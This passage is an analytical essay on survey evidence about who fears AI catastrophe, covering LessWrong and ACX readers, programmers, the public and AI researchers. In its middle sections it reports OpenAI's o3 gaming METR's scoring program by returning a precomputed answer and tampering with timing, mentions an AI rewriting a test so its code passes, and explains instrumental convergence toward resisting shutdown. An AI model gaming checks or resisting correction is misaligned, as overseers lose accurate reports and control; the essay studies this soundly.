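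The median gift to MIRI was only $100, so a few large gifts make up most of its total. MIRI was also the community's own institute, and people give to organisations they know. The list had no entry for pandemics. In answer to a separate question, respondents reported giving another $169,301 to existential-risk charities other than MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Some of that money may have gone to work on pandemics or nuclear weapons. Still, if people had simply given money to prevent whatever they thought most likely, nuclear war should have attracted more than six donors. But the malaria figure shows that these donors as a group did not treat AI as the only cause that mattered.

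LessWrong users also worried about AI for reasons other than misalignment. The 2016 survey asked people to pick their two biggest worries if machines ended nearly all employment. The rich taking all the resources got 1,066 votes, while the machines having no need for people, and starving or killing them, got 416.

### A probability that is easy to read backwards

The surveys also asked for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe that killed more than 90 per cent of people. In 2014 the average answer was 72 per cent, which implies a 28 per cent chance of such a catastrophe. The results list the 72 per cent under "P Global Catastrophic Risk", which makes it look like the chance that a catastrophe would happen.

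The organisers seem to have made the same mistake. In the 2014 results they called it weird that belief in global catastrophic risk was negatively correlated with most of the ideas in the Sequences, including support for MIRI's mission (-0.17). But a higher answer meant more confidence in safety, so the negative correlation shows that people who supported MIRI were slightly more likely to expect a catastrophe, which is not surprising. The 2013 results contain a similar remark about people who believed in life extension and simulated universes.

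Subtracting the answers from 100 per cent gives the average chance of a catastrophe, which was 32 per cent in 2011, between 27 and 29 per cent in the next three surveys, 24 per cent in 2016 and 42 per cent in 2023. The median was 20 per cent in all five earlier surveys and 35 per cent in 2023.

The 2023 organiser pointed out that, all else equal, the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 should fall a little each year as less time remains. So the rise means respondents thought the world had become much more dangerous. Over the same period, their median date for the Singularity moved from 2080 to 2040, which removed one reason for leaving AI out of a ranking that stops at 2100.

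Respondents weren't asked to name a cause, so the answers can't show that AI explains the change, though it is the most obvious explanation. The Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also fell between the two surveys, and the 2023 sample was less than a fifth the size of the earlier one. The heading may also have misled some people into giving the chance of disaster instead of the chance of safety. If beliefs had not changed since 2016, about 36 per cent of respondents would have had to make this mistake to produce the 2023 average. It is hard to believe that so many did, especially as the 2013 and 2014 surveys used the same heading and their results show no such jump. A smaller number of mistakes could still explain part of the change.

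### The Astral Codex Ten surveys

Scott Alexander's readers have answered much larger surveys. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2022* reports 7,341 participants, more than twice as many as any LessWrong survey has had. The answers are in a linked summary and a data file, rather than in the post itself. About 7,000 participants let Alexander publish their responses, with some questions removed or grouped to protect anonymity.

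The announcement doesn't include a ranking of disasters, so for now these surveys add more respondents but little new information about views on AI. With 7,000 respondents and the same proportion of programmers as LessWrong had in 2012, a survey that included a ranking question could reliably detect a gap of about two percentage points between programmers and everyone else, compared with about four in the 2012 survey.

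In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 34 per cent of respondents counted themselves without reservation as members of the community around Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and another 34 per cent answered "sorta". Because the overlap is incomplete, a survey of the blog's readers could compare those who also use LessWrong with those who have never joined it. Programmers in the second group would be a better test of the professional explanation than any LessWrong survey can provide, although they too will have read a good deal about AI from a rationalist.

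## Programmers: why the argument appeals to them, and what they answer in surveys

Programmers often find that a program has done exactly what they wrote and not what they meant. Part of the case for fearing misaligned AI generalises from that experience, which may be why it appeals to them. But surveys from 2018 suggest that Americans with a background in computing were, if anything, less worried about AI than other Americans.

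### A wish written as a program

In his November 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. This person has a device called an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The device has no mind and doesn't understand English, so its user has to write a function that assigns each outcome a probability of triggering a reset. If heads has a 99 per cent chance of triggering a reset and tails has a 1 per cent chance, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads.

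The user gives the device a photograph so that it can identify the mother, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air. She is now far from the building, so a reset is very unlikely.

The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it almost certainly triggers a reset. This doesn't guarantee that the user will be content with the outcome, because the user may die before pressing the button, as happens in the story when a flaming beam kills the user.

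Ruling out explosions wouldn't have been enough, because the mother could have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The user would also want her to escape without burns or lasting trauma, and would sacrifice the family dog only if that were necessary to save her. Yudkowsky compares adding these exceptions to programming a calculator by entering every sum separately. He concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes an entire human morality.

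A programmer will recognise the function as a specification, the explosion as a case nobody thought to test, and the button as a safety check that the program passes for the wrong reason. quinesie, a new LessWrong member who had arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, took the device as an analogy for an unfriendly AI that naively maximises what people say they want. In a preface from May 2024, Yudkowsky says the example is meant to show how much information it takes to describe human values. He insists that it isn't literally about AI, and adds that the argument that AI could kill everyone needs other premises too.

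Some programmers find those premises ridiculous. *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb. He argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which makes a fuller version of the argument.

### Minds are computations

The argument assumes that a machine could be at least as capable as a person. Programmers are used to running one program on many kinds of hardware, so they may find it natural that thinking could run on silicon as well as in a brain. Cegłowski accepts this premise but notes that some people don't. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks quantum effects in the brain add something a computer would lack, and some religious people think a mind needs a soul.

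Even if these critics are right, the danger may remain. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell say that the risk comes from "deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", which doesn't require a malevolent consciousness. The hypothetical Outcome Pump, for example, has no mind and still kills two people. To answer Dafoe and Russell, a critic would have to show that not just consciousness but also planning and persuasion depend on something no computer can do.

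### A program does what is written

Programming supports this premise more than it supports any of the others, but language models seem to have weakened it. If someone asks a chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main, because it has learned from a huge amount of text what people mean by such requests. One can reasonably object that the Outcome Pump is dangerous only because it doesn't understand English.

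Yudkowsky replies in his preface that he never claimed a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. The issue is whether it would act on them, since even a con artist understands what the victim wants.

A case from 2025 supports this reply. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a piece of code run faster. A scoring program was to check the code's output and time it. o3 instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether the user had intended this, o3 answered no.

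So o3 could describe the intention and still pursued the score, which supports the premise in a modified form. Nobody wrote o3's behaviour line by line, and it disobeyed its instruction in English but satisfied the scoring code. One might expect this of a system whose training rewarded high scores, although a single case can't establish the cause.

The case doesn't test the argument's other premises. METR wanted something easy to describe, so the incident provides little evidence about the complexity of human values. METR also noticed the trick and could correct the scoring program, and o3 did not make itself more intelligent.

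### Human values are hard to write down

Yudkowsky thinks a finite description of human values exists, but that it would be long, and that nobody can tell in advance which parts a task will need. The obvious objection today is that nobody has to write the description. Given a plan for rescuing the mother, a language model can flag the explosion, the trauma and probably the death of the dog as problems. In some form, it already contains much of the description Yudkowsky thought people would have to supply.

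The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further, saying in an interview that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). That seems too confident, because o3 shows that a system can identify what someone wants without doing it. o3 is far from superintelligent, but nobody has shown that more intelligence would fix this.

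A more modest proposal is to have one model judge another's plans. But a system searching hard for plans the judge will approve may find bad plans that the judge wrongly approves as well as good ones, much as o3 found a weakness in METR's scoring program. How often this happens will depend on how good the judge is and how hard the system searches, which researchers can measure.

The dispute is therefore now about how to train a system to act on values, rather than how to write them down. This matters for the explanation based on programming experience, because most programmers have never trained a large AI model. Someone who has spent ten years debugging payroll software knows a lot about bad specifications, but has no special insight into what a neural network learns from training.

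### A capable system may not let itself be patched

Ordinary programs don't resist when a programmer fixes a bug, so programming experience counts, if anything, against this premise. Its supporters reach it by reasoning about goals. In Swoboda and colleagues' account of the argument, a system with almost any final goal is more likely to achieve that goal if it stays in operation, acquires resources and keeps the goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to stop its makers from shutting it down or altering it, and it might succeed if it were far more intelligent than they are.

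The regret button is a small example of this. Killing the user is one way to keep the button from being pressed, and nothing in the Outcome Pump's function rules that out, even though the Pump has no drive to survive.

Cegłowski objects that intelligence brings neither ambition nor power. He says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He also argues that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. Cegłowski expects a complex mind to have complex motives, so a machine that could discuss Shakespeare would be unlikely to have paperclips as its only goal.

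The roommate is a fair counterexample to the idea that every intelligent being seeks power. But companies train AI systems to complete tasks, and would be unlikely to sell one that was idle. The animals are less convincing counterexamples, because the emus survived only one short campaign, and people have driven many other species to extinction, often without meaning to.

He also argues that programmers are too bad at their jobs to solve the problem. He says they can't even build a secure webcam, and he points to a project on Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where a design flaw let someone drain tens of millions of dollars. He doubts that the same profession could write a set of values that survives thousands of rounds of self-modification. This is a good argument against that solution, but it makes the danger look worse, since careless programmers are more likely to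 give a machine the wrong goals.

### Software copies and improves fast

It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a programmer, but seconds to copy a program. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine that improved its own intelligence would then be better at making the next improvement. Enough of these improvements could leave humans far behind in a short time.

Cegłowski's objections are stronger here. He points out that he can't find the part of his brain that is "good at neurosurgery", operate on it and become a better neurosurgeon, because brains are too interconnected, and artificial minds may be too. Children need years of contact with the world before they can reason well, and an AI may also have to learn in real time. He also argues that intelligence belongs partly to civilisation as a whole, since Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make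 a microchip if they had to start on a desert island.

Only the first system has to learn slowly, as a child does, because every copy starts with what the first one learned. An AI could also draw on human knowledge and pay people to do things for it, so it wouldn't be like someone on a desert island. And if it could write better training software, it could use that to build a successor instead of operating on its own brain.

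That last possibility was speculative in 2016, when Cegłowski said that progress came mainly from feeding more data to fairly simple networks. AI systems now write a good deal of software, so it no longer seems far-fetched. But running experiments, training models and building chip factories still take time. These replies make rapid improvement plausible, but they don't show how rapid it would be.

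### "String theory for computer programmers"

Cegłowski also explains AI risk's appeal to his colleagues by calling it "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about and was, at the time, impossible to test by experiment. He doesn't trust people who follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and feel confident in it.

He is right to distrust long chains of reasoning. If each of the five premises independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent. People who find every step convincing can easily overlook this. But a 33 per cent chance would still be alarming, and the premises aren't independent. The danger might not require all of them, as Dafoe and Russell's reply about consciousness shows.

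Cegłowski borrows another reason for caution from Scott Alexander, who, when he was young, believed each crackpot history he read, then believed its rebuttal, and decided that he couldn't trust his own judgement. Cegłowski thinks the circumstances of a belief can be a better guide than the arguments for it. He gives the example of strangers in robes who argue flawlessly that a UFO is coming. However, a reader who distrusts clever arguments also has to distrust Cegłowski's.

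Even if the argument appeals to the sort of person who programs, programmers as a group don't necessarily worry more than other people. Those who find it irresistible could be mostly programmers and still be a minority of the profession, just as string theorists are a minority of physicists.

### What developers found dangerous

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's technical questions, surveys its users every year. The 2018 survey sampled 100,000 coders in 183 countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society*. Respondents were given four aspects of increasingly advanced AI and chose the most dangerous and the most exciting. The figures come from Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* (2018), except those for fairness, which were calculated by subtracting the other three from 100%.

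| Aspect of AI | Most dangerous | Most exciting |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms making important decisions | about 28% | 23.5% |
| AI surpassing human intelligence | about 28% | 23.3% |
| Changing definitions of "fairness" in decisions by algorithms and people | about 24% | about 12% |
| Increasing automation of jobs | 19.8% | 40.8% |

Slightly more than 25 per cent of developers picked AI surpassing human intelligence as the greatest danger, and random choice among the four options would have given it 25 per cent. Almost as many developers found it the most exciting prospect. According to ADTmag (2018), nearly 73 per cent of respondents were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers.

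Some developers who chose superhuman AI may have been more worried about the companies that would own it than about its goals. The options also covered only AI, so a developer who chose superhuman AI might still have considered nuclear war a much greater risk.

ADTmag reports that designers and mobile developers were the most worried about AI surpassing human intelligence, while Tech Monitor describes data scientists as more concerned with algorithmic fairness. If technical knowledge caused the fear of superhuman AI, data scientists should have feared it more than designers did. These reports are only slight evidence against that explanation, because many data scientists knew little about the most advanced AI research.

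The respondents were volunteers. Stack Overflow reports that more than 90 per cent were men and about three quarters of the professional developers were under 35. Nobody put the same question to a comparable group of people in other jobs, so the survey can't show whether being a programmer affected the answers. Later editions have concentrated on AI coding tools, including whether developers use and trust them, and don't directly update these results.

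### How Americans ranked AI among global risks

GovAI (2019), a report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, provides a better test because it compares people with and without a computing background in the same survey. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the report between 6 and 14 June 2018. It matched and weighted the sample to resemble the adult population, which makes the results far more representative than those of the LessWrong or Stack Overflow surveys.

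Zhang and Dafoe defined a global risk as an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Each respondent saw five risks, drawn at random from a list of 15, and estimated how likely each was to happen within ten years and how bad its effects would be. The table adds together the relevant answers from GovAI's published questionnaire results.

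| Risk | At least 60% likely within ten years | Severe or catastrophic if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 63% | 64% |
| Cyber attacks | 62% | 61% |
| Extreme weather | 56% | 55% |
| Terrorist attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Conflict between major countries | 49% | 53% |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 47% | 53% |
| Failure to address climate change | 45% | 43% |
| Global recession | 43% | 50% |
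| Water crises | 42% | 64% |
| Failure of regional or global governance | 38% | 44% |
| Food crises | 37% | 58% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 35% | 53% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 33% | 69% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28% | 35% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 26% | 37% |

AI came next to last for likelihood and last for severity. Most of the risks were each judged by only about 600 people, so chance could account for gaps of a few points. AI's severity figure is low partly because 15 per cent of respondents answered "I don't know". GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* also compares average scores, and by that measure respondents rated AI about as harmful as failure to address climate change, but less likely.

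This ranking covers much milder events than the LessWrong one. A recession can meet the 10 per cent threshold without killing anybody, and the ten-year limit excludes anything respondents expected later. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans either didn't regard AI as a substantial global risk or feared its effects in the more distant future.

Answers to another question support the second reading, at least for a minority. GovAI asked about the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Twelve per cent of respondents chose "extremely bad", an option whose wording included possible human extinction. Another 22 per cent expected the effect to be bad on balance, and 26 per cent expected it to be good or extremely good.

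### A computing background went with support for AI

| | With computer science or programming experience | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Support developing AI | 58% | 31% |
| Support developing high-level machine intelligence | 45% | 23% |

Both differences in GovAI remained significant after Zhang and Dafoe controlled for age, gender, education, income, politics and other characteristics. So they don't arise merely because people with computing experience tend to be richer and better educated, and are more often male.

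Zhang and Dafoe also asked how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage 13 problems with AI. People with a computer science or engineering degree rated all 13 as less important than other people did. The problems included AI systems making decisions against their users' values and accidents in military or infrastructure systems that killed at least 10 per cent of humanity. Zhang calls these graduates' attitude "techno-optimism" in *How social science research can inform AI governance*.

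These findings point the opposite way from the usual claim about programmers, and they count against both professional bias and general technical knowledge as explanations of the belief. Self-interest would explain them better, if people with computing skills expect to gain from AI and therefore welcome it. The findings also make it harder to attribute the concern on LessWrong to the number of programmers there, especially as the forum's programmers were barely more likely than its other members to rank AI first.

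Dafoe and Russell had publicly argued in 2016 that AI could be an existential risk, so Dafoe had no obvious reason to want a result that made people with technical training look unconcerned.

The comparison has a serious weakness. According to GovAI's methodology appendix, the group with "computer science or programming experience" contains 735 people, but only 222 respondents in the whole survey said they had programming experience, so they make up at most 30 per cent of the group. This implies that the group includes anyone who had taken even one college course in computer science. The 195 people with degrees are a clearer category, but it includes engineers whether or not they write software.

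Support for developing AI is also an imperfect measure of worry, because people can want powerful AI for its benefits and still think it might go terribly wrong. Among all respondents, support for developing high-level machine intelligence had a correlation of 0.69 with the long-run effect they expected from it. That is strong, but some supporters could still have been afraid. A more direct test would compare the shares of programmers and non-programmers who chose "extremely bad". Anyone could run it, since the researchers have put their data online, but with only 222 programmers the answer would be rough.

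An average can also hide a small group with extreme views. If 2 per cent of programmers and 0.5 per cent of everyone else regarded misaligned AI as the greatest threat to humanity, programmers would be four times as likely to hold that belief, but a survey of 222 programmers would include only four or five who held it. The other 217 or so could easily make programmers as a group look more enthusiastic about AI than the public. The weaker claim from the LessWrong thread, that computer scientists are more likely than others to think AI is the biggest problem, could therefore still be true, although Zhang and Dafoe's results make it less likely.

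Expectations about timing may explain part of the optimism. The median respondent with a computer science or engineering degree gave a 73 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2068, compared with 88 per cent for the median respondent without one. The gap for 2028 was much smaller, at 50 against 54 per cent. If respondents with these degrees thought powerful AI was further off, they had less reason to call its problems urgent, whatever effects they expected it to have.

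Gender doesn't explain why fear of advanced AI is associated with programmers either. Some writers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, have suggested that this fear is mainly a male concern, which could explain the association because most programmers are men. But in GovAI's survey, men were more likely than women to support developing high-level machine intelligence, by 39 per cent to 25 per cent.

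### Newer evidence

These answers all date from 2018, before chatbots were in everyday use and before AI could write most kinds of software. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a later overview of opinion polls, finds that the American and British publics may be more concerned than optimistic, although results vary between surveys. Another comparison of programmers with similar people in other jobs would be needed to show whether programmers' views have moved in the same direction.

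Pew Research Center (2025) compared the American public with AI experts on questions such as whether AI will be able to think on its own. This comparison is more useful for testing the effect of specialist knowledge than that of programming. Zhang's *Public Opinion Toward AI* lists the effect of experience with AI and knowledge about it as a question for future research.

Programmers have gained a lot of experience with AI systems since 2018, and it could have moved their views either way. A developer who has watched an AI system rewrite a test to make its own code pass may find Yudkowsky's story more believable, while one who has used the same system every day for two years without serious trouble may find it less believable. Developers' views on job automation have probably changed most. In 2018, when few of them had reason to think AI would automate their own jobs, 41 per cent called the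 automation of jobs the most exciting thing about AI.

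## AI researchers and AI company staff

AI researchers are a better test than programmers of whether knowing how AI works makes people afraid of it, because most programmers have never trained a large AI model. Around half of the researchers who answered the latest large survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10 per cent or more.

However, none of the large surveys of AI researchers included a question comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics. A researcher who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent might put the risk from nuclear war at 15 per cent or at a tenth of one per cent, and the published results would be the same. The surveys are therefore good evidence of how seriously researchers take the danger from AI, though they provide almost no evidence of whether researchers consider it the greatest danger.

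### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 21% | 5% |
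| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question. Respondents estimated the chances of five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical researcher was hopeful overall but thought a disaster possible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome, 25 for a good one, 20 for a neutral one, 10 for a bad one and 5 for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. (Medians needn't add up to 100.)

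From 2022 Grace also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives three versions of this question for 2023, of which each respondent saw one at random:

- the chance that future AI advances will cause such an outcome (median 5 per cent)
- the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause it (10 per cent)
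- the chance that AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years (5 per cent)

Only the second question is specifically about losing control of AI. The first also covers, for example, a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, so it should have received higher answers, but it received lower ones in both 2022 and 2023. The most likely reason is that a specific account of how things go wrong makes the outcome easier to imagine, in which case a few words can double the median answer.

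The median for the first version doubled again between 2023 and 2024, from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose only slightly, from 16.2 per cent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3 per cent in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the new results. People tend to answer in round numbers, which makes the median jump. With all three versions combined, 51 per cent of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If one in fifty had written 5 instead of 10, the median would have been below 10. Rounding is a weaker explanation for the 26 per cent who gave at least 25 per cent.

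Researchers also expect powerful AI sooner than they used to. In 2016 the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and in 2024 by 2042. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a similar date from an earlier, smaller poll, whose median respondent gave an even chance by some time between 2040 and 2050. Yet when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

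The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, and they predate everything AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

### The dispute over who replied

Nine in ten of the people Grace wrote to in 2024 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. A critic commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, raised this problem and doubted that so many respondents could all be experts. Someone replied that the survey was aimed at people who publish machine learning research, not risk specialists, and that few of these researchers had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the questions were framed and reported critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such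 as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Grace responds to the framing objection by saying that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. On non-response, she cites the low dropout rate as well as the payments and the vague invitation. About 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end.

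Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. Those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. Someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn people about it. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

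A comparison with a self-selected sample supports the same conclusion. Before a public event at Harvard began, the audience answered an adapted version of the same question. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, and their median fell in the band from 40 to 60 per cent, which is roughly what one would expect from people who attend because of the topic. AI Impacts' respondents gave much lower answers, although the wording differed slightly and the two surveys were more than two years apart.

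This doesn't address the opposite possibility, that researchers who find the subject ridiculous recognise the survey and refuse to take part. Grace knows of a few who have. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Grace thinks such people are unlikely to make up as much as a tenth of those who didn't reply.

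If a tenth of the non-respondents are sceptics who would all have answered below 10 per cent, and the rest resemble the people who took part, the share of researchers who give at least 10 per cent falls from 51 to 46 per cent. For it to fall to a third, about four in ten non-respondents would have to be such sceptics. That is possible, but nobody has produced evidence for it. Non-response also causes some bias in the other direction, since people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk.

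Another objection is that people who write "5 per cent" may mean something much smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is minute and wants to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are fair, but neither shows that people would defend their 5 per cent if asked another way.

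Grace says the estimates are rough and that the survey leaves unclear what sort of disaster respondents have in mind. Some wrote in their comments about permanent disempowerment rather than death. A headline about the "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead even if its numbers are right.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent gave existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts considers this survey weaker than its own. The response rate was 4 per cent, the team was not transparent about how it chose whom to invite, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers.

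Even so, the two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation some day and worry more about the fake videos already in circulation. AI Impacts' own respondents seem to think this way. In 2024 they rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years:

| Scenario | Deserves substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
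| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control their populations; inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

By this measure, AI researchers don't put misaligned AI first even among the dangers of AI. But the measure is flawed because it counts "substantial" and "extreme" concern together. A researcher who is extremely worried about misaligned AI and moderately worried about deepfakes may count equally toward both. A small group could therefore be extremely worried about misaligned AI without affecting its position in the table.

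The news site Cybernews got a similar result from 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most of them thought the major risks were how people would use AI and its effects on society. But 30 per cent also found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small and a media company chose it, so these figures are weaker evidence than AI Impacts'.

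*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if present trends continue. The risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with practical countermeasures included inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks. The examples of catastrophic harm included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so an expert could agree with all of these estimates and still think human extinction very unlikely.

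Support for safety research has grown, but it doesn't measure fear of extinction either. In 2016, 47 per cent of researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The figure was 68 per cent in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in AI Impacts' 2024 round 72 per cent wanted more safety research. The 2021 paper defined AI safety broadly, to include making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which researchers could support without fearing extinction. Researchers also disagree about the pace of progress. In 2024, 34 per cent said a faster pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent said a slower one and 29 per cent said the current one.

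### Whether knowledge makes people worry

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is almost zero. They disagree even though all three understand how the technology works, so ignorance of it can't be the reason.

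AI experts as a group are more optimistic about AI than the public. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. If knowing about AI made people fear it, experts should be less optimistic than the public. The survey doesn't settle the question, because someone can expect AI to do a lot of good and also see a 10 per cent chance that it causes a catastrophe.

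Experts have also doubted some of the argument's premises. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the case for an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, was broadly correct. Half put the probability at 40 per cent or less, and 29 per cent put it above 60 per cent. AI systems wrote little software then, so researchers might well answer differently now.

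A more specific idea is that experts disagree because they differ in their knowledge of AI safety, rather than of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reason for expecting AI systems to resist being switched off. 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

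People who knew AI safety concepts were less dismissive of the risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Knowledge of ordinary machine learning was, if anything, associated with being more dismissive. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a statistical tool, were more likely to think advanced AI was too distant to worry about (a correlation of 0.28).

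The evidence is thin for Field's suggestion that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was only -0.23. Knowing about the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety concepts, had no correlation stronger than -0.12 with any of the five beliefs Field compared.

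The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Their job requires them to know these terms, and they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, with a mean of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also knew far more about instrumental convergence than everyone else, a group of that size could produce a correlation of -0.23 even if there were no link among the other hundred participants.

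Worry could also lead to knowledge, since researchers who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than those who think it science fiction. Field included a relevant experiment, in which participants rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts chosen at random. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

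The experiment would have detected only a large effect, because just 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and the reading took a few minutes. Still, the result counts against the idea that researchers are sceptical merely because nobody has shown them the argument. Of the four texts, participants found an extract by Stuart Russell the most convincing. Russell wrote a standard AI textbook, and about 100 AI researchers interviewed in 2022 had also preferred material by people in their own field. Researchers may therefore be influenced by who makes the argument as well as by its content.

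In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had thought a great deal about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. If thinking about the subject persuaded people, the difference should be much larger. Following machine learning students through an AI safety course, with places assigned by lottery, would show far better than any of these surveys whether thinking about the risk makes people more concerned or concern leads them to think about it.

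Field's respondents were less divided than online debate suggests. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. It is reasonable to hold both views, and at least a fifth of respondents must have done so.

### Staff of AI companies

AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the surveys draw their samples. Most of what we know about those companies' staff comes from people who chose to speak out.

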